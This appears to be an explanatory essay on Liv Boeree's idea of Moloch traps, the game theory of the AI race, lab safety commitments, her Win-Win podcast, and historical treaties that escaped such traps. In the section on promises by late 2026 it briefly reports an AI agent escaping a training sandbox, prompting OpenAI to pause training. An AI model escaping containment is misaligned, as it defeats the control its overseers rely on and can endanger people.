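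The same reasoning applies to a single lab's decision. Suppose racing gains a lab 4 and adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Racing is worthwhile only if the lab values its own loss in a disaster at less than 40, because a tenth of 40 is 4. If the loss is 100, the lab accepts an expected loss of 10 for a gain of 4. But if rivals are racing anyway, one more racer may add only 2 points of risk, and then racing is worthwhile for any loss below 200. This is why the argument "they will build it if we don't" is effective even among people who take the danger seriously.

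*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, this happens once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two rivals who both put the risk above the threshold could keep an agreement to pause without punishments, provided each could check that the other was keeping it.

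That threshold depends on what the racers stand to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified game in which a disaster wipes out a reckless developer's own winnings and does no other harm. In that game, mutual safety becomes stable only when the maximum risk reaches about 52%. A leader may also value winning very highly. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that someone in power could see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever.

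Companies are racing, but Grace argues that this doesn't prove racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In Time, she earlier described people crossing thin ice, one of whom thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". The chief executives Boeree describes reason the same way when they trust their own team more than a rival's. If several labs each believe they are the careful one, each can think that racing makes the world safer.

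Even if Grace is right, AI still fits Boeree's broad category, because players can get stuck in an assurance game too. But the remedy changes from penalties to trust backed by a reliable means of checking. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call a race between countries to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" and think cooperation is in each country's own interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that trust will come easily: racing encourages secrecy, and officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

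### Promises and proposals by late 2026

The two promises that Boeree praised did not last in their original form. In May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to use the 20%. Anthropic's policy lasted longer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months of it, which is roughly what would happen in a race to the top. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors continued would help nobody. Boeree had described the same dilemma in her talk, and the decision supports the commenter who doubted that willing leaders would be enough.

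However, a lab can stop for a time without waiting for the others, at least when it has just seen the danger for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

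Altman and Brockman concluded that labs need common rules so that careful ones don't get left behind. On 30 November they proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. They also did not say who would check compliance, which is what an assurance game needs most.

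They suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where he published the company's own scores. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he judged shared safety measures to be more urgent. Perplexity scores are information about capability, which is the kind that raises the danger in the 2013 model. Whether it does so here depends on how close the labs are and how much a small lead is worth.

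Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted this one. Developers take the measurement before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argued that the score therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. Boeree had likewise complained that likes and profits leave out too much. People who chase such numbers neglect whatever is left out, but a limit would give labs a reason to concentrate on it.

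## How the series led to the Win-Win podcast and its vocabulary

Boeree invented the character WinWin while making the second film. She told Fridman that Moloch poses as the god of win-lose but is really the god of lose-lose, because everyone who plays its games ends up worse off. The series needed an opposite to Moloch, and she decided on WinWin's personality before she knew what the character could do. WinWin is purple and turquoise, mischievous but very wise, and uses the name "Omnia" for official functions, whereas Moloch is red and black and cares about a single goal.

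WinWin enjoys games with winners and losers but "ring-fences" them so that they do little damage to anyone else. Boeree gave Hear This Idea an example of what such a fence might look like. She was appalled when drones drew an advert for Candy Crush across a city's night sky. Yet she would rather live in a world with one city full of billboards than in a world with none, provided a firm boundary kept them out of the suburbs, farmland and national parks. Holding such a boundary is the difficult part, and she told Fridman that she didn't know how WinWin would defeat Moloch.

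By the summer of 2023, Boeree was defining Moloch more philosophically, as whatever permanently stops new complexity from emerging, and WinWin as whatever allows more of it. Borrowing from the book *Finite and Infinite Games*, she also said that Moloch wants to win the current game, while WinWin wants everyone to be able to keep playing. Her interviewer objected that white noise is extremely complex and nobody wants a universe full of it. Boeree replied that she meant a mixture of pattern and randomness. The definition is still little help with real decisions. For example, eradicating smallpox permanently removed a form of life, but hardly anyone would call that an example of Moloch.

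### From a character to a podcast

Boeree also told Fridman that she wanted to start a podcast called Win Win, about "positive sum stuff". Social media consultants kept advising her to stick to one narrow formula. She disliked this advice for the same reason she objects to likes and retweets as measures of value. She was still developing the character in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), an interview published two weeks before the third video, includes a segment headed "Moloch and WinWin".

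That summer, Boeree told Hear This Idea that she had recently launched the podcast. In the trailer, *COMING SOON*, she reminded listeners of the YouTube channel on which she would "dress up as scary game-theory monsters". She named Molly Bloom, who once ran illegal poker games in Los Angeles and New York, as her first guest.

The conversation with Schmachtenberger became episode 00 retroactively. It appears in the *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* audio feed between an episode about a Starship launch in November 2024 and one from early 2025, which suggests that she added it around then.

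### Where the phrases came from

Moloch did not appear in the show's general description at first. When the podcast had 27 episodes, Boeree promised to change "seemingly win-lose situations into Win-Wins". In the current description, she invites listeners to "help defeat Moloch by turning lose-lose dilemmas into clear win-wins". The new wording is more accurate because a lose-lose dilemma has an outcome that is better for both sides, which a strictly win-lose game lacks.

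The current description opens with "Don't hate the players, change the game", which is also the tagline of her newsletter. According to Video Highlight, her October 2023 TED talk ended on the same thought. The line reworks the old saying "don't hate the player, hate the game", replacing hatred of the game with a call to change it.

| Phrase | Where Boeree got it | An example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
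| Moloch trap | Her own name for a multipolar trap | "Moloch Traps in Tennis", a chapter with the player Marcus Daniell |
| Media Moloch | The subject of her second film | "Other Solutions To the Media Moloch", a chapter with Harleen Kaur, founder of the news site Ground News |
| Lose-lose | Ordinary English | Notes to an episode with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, on making AI a win-win instead |
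| Change the game | Her twist on the old saying | Notes to an October 2025 episode with Jim Rutt, which ask whether it is time to do so |
| Third attractor | Schmachtenberger | "Creating the Third Attractor State", a chapter in an episode on nihilism |

Boeree borrowed the term "generator function" from Schmachtenberger too, and told Fridman so when he admired it. The term means a single process that keeps producing different catastrophic risks, and she thinks Moloch is one.

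Rutt, a complexity scientist, co-founded a movement called Game B. Its members call the present economy "Game A" and say it runs on one signal, the return on money. Game B would reward many kinds of value and rely on local, self-governing communities. Boeree told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that she was no expert on it, but after Rutt's death in 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, *Win-Win*, that the movement had "massively inspired my thinking".

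The podcast still uses the films to explain Moloch. A 2025 episode with Dominic Cummings, formerly chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, has a chapter called "Moloch, Incentives & Political sacrifice", and its notes link to the media film as a "Moloch explainer". The notes to a January 2026 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen link to Alexander's essay instead.

Other people have adopted her usage. Topol told her that it was "exceedingly important" to see the AI race as a Moloch trap. *Liv Boeree ~ Non-Zero Hero* (2025), a short episode from the Non-Zero-Sum project, credits her with introducing its host to Moloch. It also mentions her appearance on the British game show *Golden Balls*, where she took the selfish option in a final round that is close to a prisoner's dilemma.

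### Two ways out of a trap

Boeree told Clearer Thinking that there are two ways to solve a Moloch trap. One is to redesign the rules so they no longer reward the harmful move. The other is to get the players to see where they are all heading, so each accepts a small loss now for everyone's long-term good. She said both seemed "equally impossible, frankly" for a problem as large as clickbait.

In the fish farm example, a farmer gains $299 a month by switching off the filter, so a fine of $300 removes the temptation. Persuasion is harder, because a farmer who runs a filter while the other 999 pollute loses $299 a month. But it doesn't have to reach everyone. If k farmers run filters, each of them earns k − 300 dollars a month and each of the others earns k dollars. Once there are 301 volunteers, they are all better off than they would be in a fully polluted lake. With 500 volunteers, each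 earns $200, but the other 500 farmers each earn $500 without running filters, and any volunteer can join them.

Persuasion therefore needs a way to deal with free riders. Boeree's examples are the spread of the belief that slavery is wrong, which led some people to give up slaves though it left them worse off, and concern for animals, which began to change social norms before there were laws to enforce. Greenberg added that people who run dogfights face disgrace as well as prosecution. Boeree and Greenberg agreed that gossip helped early human groups deal with selfish members, who could lose their reputation and eventually their place in the group.

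But disgrace and expulsion are penalties, so they change the incentives. Much of the second way out is therefore the same as the first, except that no government is involved. Boeree came close to saying this later in the interview, when she concluded that many traps need both education and enforcement, so that people who act selflessly can expect to be rewarded and people who act selfishly can expect to be punished.

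She is also hopeful about technology that makes trust unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg described a proposal to use related techniques in disarmament, so inspectors could confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning how it worked. He also mentioned Kickstarter, which collects money for a project only if pledges reach a set total. This protects backers from being the only ones to pay, the main worry in an assurance game. It does less about people who would rather let others pay, which is the problem on the lake.

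### Traps that countries have escaped

Boeree bases much of her hope on three international agreements, which she described to Clearer Thinking and Hear This Idea. The first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were cheap and useful, so she thinks that in theory the problem should have been too hard to solve. She credits the ban and the substitutes that industry developed with solving it.

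The treaty's design also mattered. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries stood to lose more trade as others joined. From the early 1990s, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. These measures reduced the conflict between a government's own interest and protecting the ozone layer. The treaty is therefore an excellent example of changing the rules rather than persuading players to accept a loss.

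Her second example is the fall in the number of nuclear weapons, from about 60,000 to 12,000 or 13,000 by her figures. The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all of them, so two governments could make most of the cuts. Each country had so many that it could scrap thousands and still destroy the other, so a rival would gain little by hiding a few. Treaties also let each side inspect the other's bases, and the end of the Cold War made both less afraid. These conditions can disappear. Boeree said in 2023 that the agreements were beginning to weaken, and New START, which limited the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

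She adds that Argentina chose not to build nuclear weapons, and calls this stepping out of the game at a short-term risk. Brazil, Argentina's neighbour and rival, also had a nuclear programme, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. Each could hold back because it could see that the other was doing the same.

The third agreement is the Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries signed in 1959 to reserve the continent for peaceful purposes. They gave up little, since nobody had found a profitable way to exploit it. Seven of them claimed territory there, and the treaty put the claims on hold without requiring anyone to abandon them. It also let members inspect one another's stations. The treaty prevented a race that had hardly begun, which is easier than stopping one after the players have invested heavily.

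Boeree is right that these agreements show countries can escape such traps. But they succeeded where countries could bear the losses from restraint and had some assurance about what others would do. None of them depended mainly on governments accepting a serious loss while their rivals gained.

### One name for many problems

The case for Boeree's vocabulary is that it helps people recognise the same pattern in different situations. Someone who understands the example of beauty filters can also see the pattern in professional tennis or in plastic packaging, where a chief executive who pays for better materials expects competitors to keep using the cheap ones. The name Moloch also shifts attention from the executive's character to the costs the company can leave to others.

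The slogan can excuse players too easily, though, because some of them write the rules. Fridman pointed out that social media companies design the game their users play. Boeree also worries about the attitudes of some AI leaders, which "Don't hate the players" leaves out.

In February 2026, Boeree made an episode about AI models playing poker in a paid partnership with Google DeepMind, a competitor in the AI race. It was the channel's first such deal. She told listeners that the views were hers but that there were "direct financial incentives" behind the interview. Disclosing this is sensible if, as she argues, incentives can influence people who mean well.

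A more serious weakness is that people cannot use the name to warn others beforehand, since Boeree applies it only to competitions that turn out badly. She can answer that the word "trap" in "Moloch trap" describes a structure people can check in advance, by working out what each player gains from the harmful move and what happens to everyone if they all make it. The fish farmers could work this out before anyone switched off a filter. For AI, people dispute the payoffs, so calling the competition a Moloch trap does not show that it is one.

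The name also covers games that need different remedies, and Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) shows why this matters. Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, objected to treating everyone who shares a resource as a prisoner who cannot change the game. She studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had been fighting over the best fishing places. They listed the places, assigned them by lot and moved along by one each day, so that everybody got a turn at the good ones. The system was easy to enforce, because anyone who took another boat's place would meet that boat's owner there.

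This counts against the lesson Boeree draws from the stadium, that a crowd needs coordination from above. It counts less against her wider view, since she also wants decentralised coordination and thinks people cooperate by default. She could also reply that the successful cases Ostrom studied involved fairly small groups who depended on one resource and could watch each other. Instagram's users are not such a group. There are only a few AI companies, but the people they might harm have no say in their decisions.

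Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic, raises a different doubt in his essay "Moloch Hasn't Won" (2019). He argues that competition is rarely fierce enough to destroy everything else of value, and that the world still contains a great deal that rivals could have sacrificed but haven't. Boeree's interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that one reason is that even a company with bad aims pursues them rather badly, because quarterly results give it slow, crude feedback and it becomes less efficient as it grows.

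Boeree agreed, but she doubted that AI systems would have the same limits, since much of a company's inefficiency comes from its people. She also said that social pressure was enough to restrain selfish people until technology became so powerful, and that one person with enough of it could now ruin things for everyone. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and perhaps AI, where a single failure could do that much harm. It is much weaker for beauty filters, which have made many people unhappy but which people are still free to stop using.
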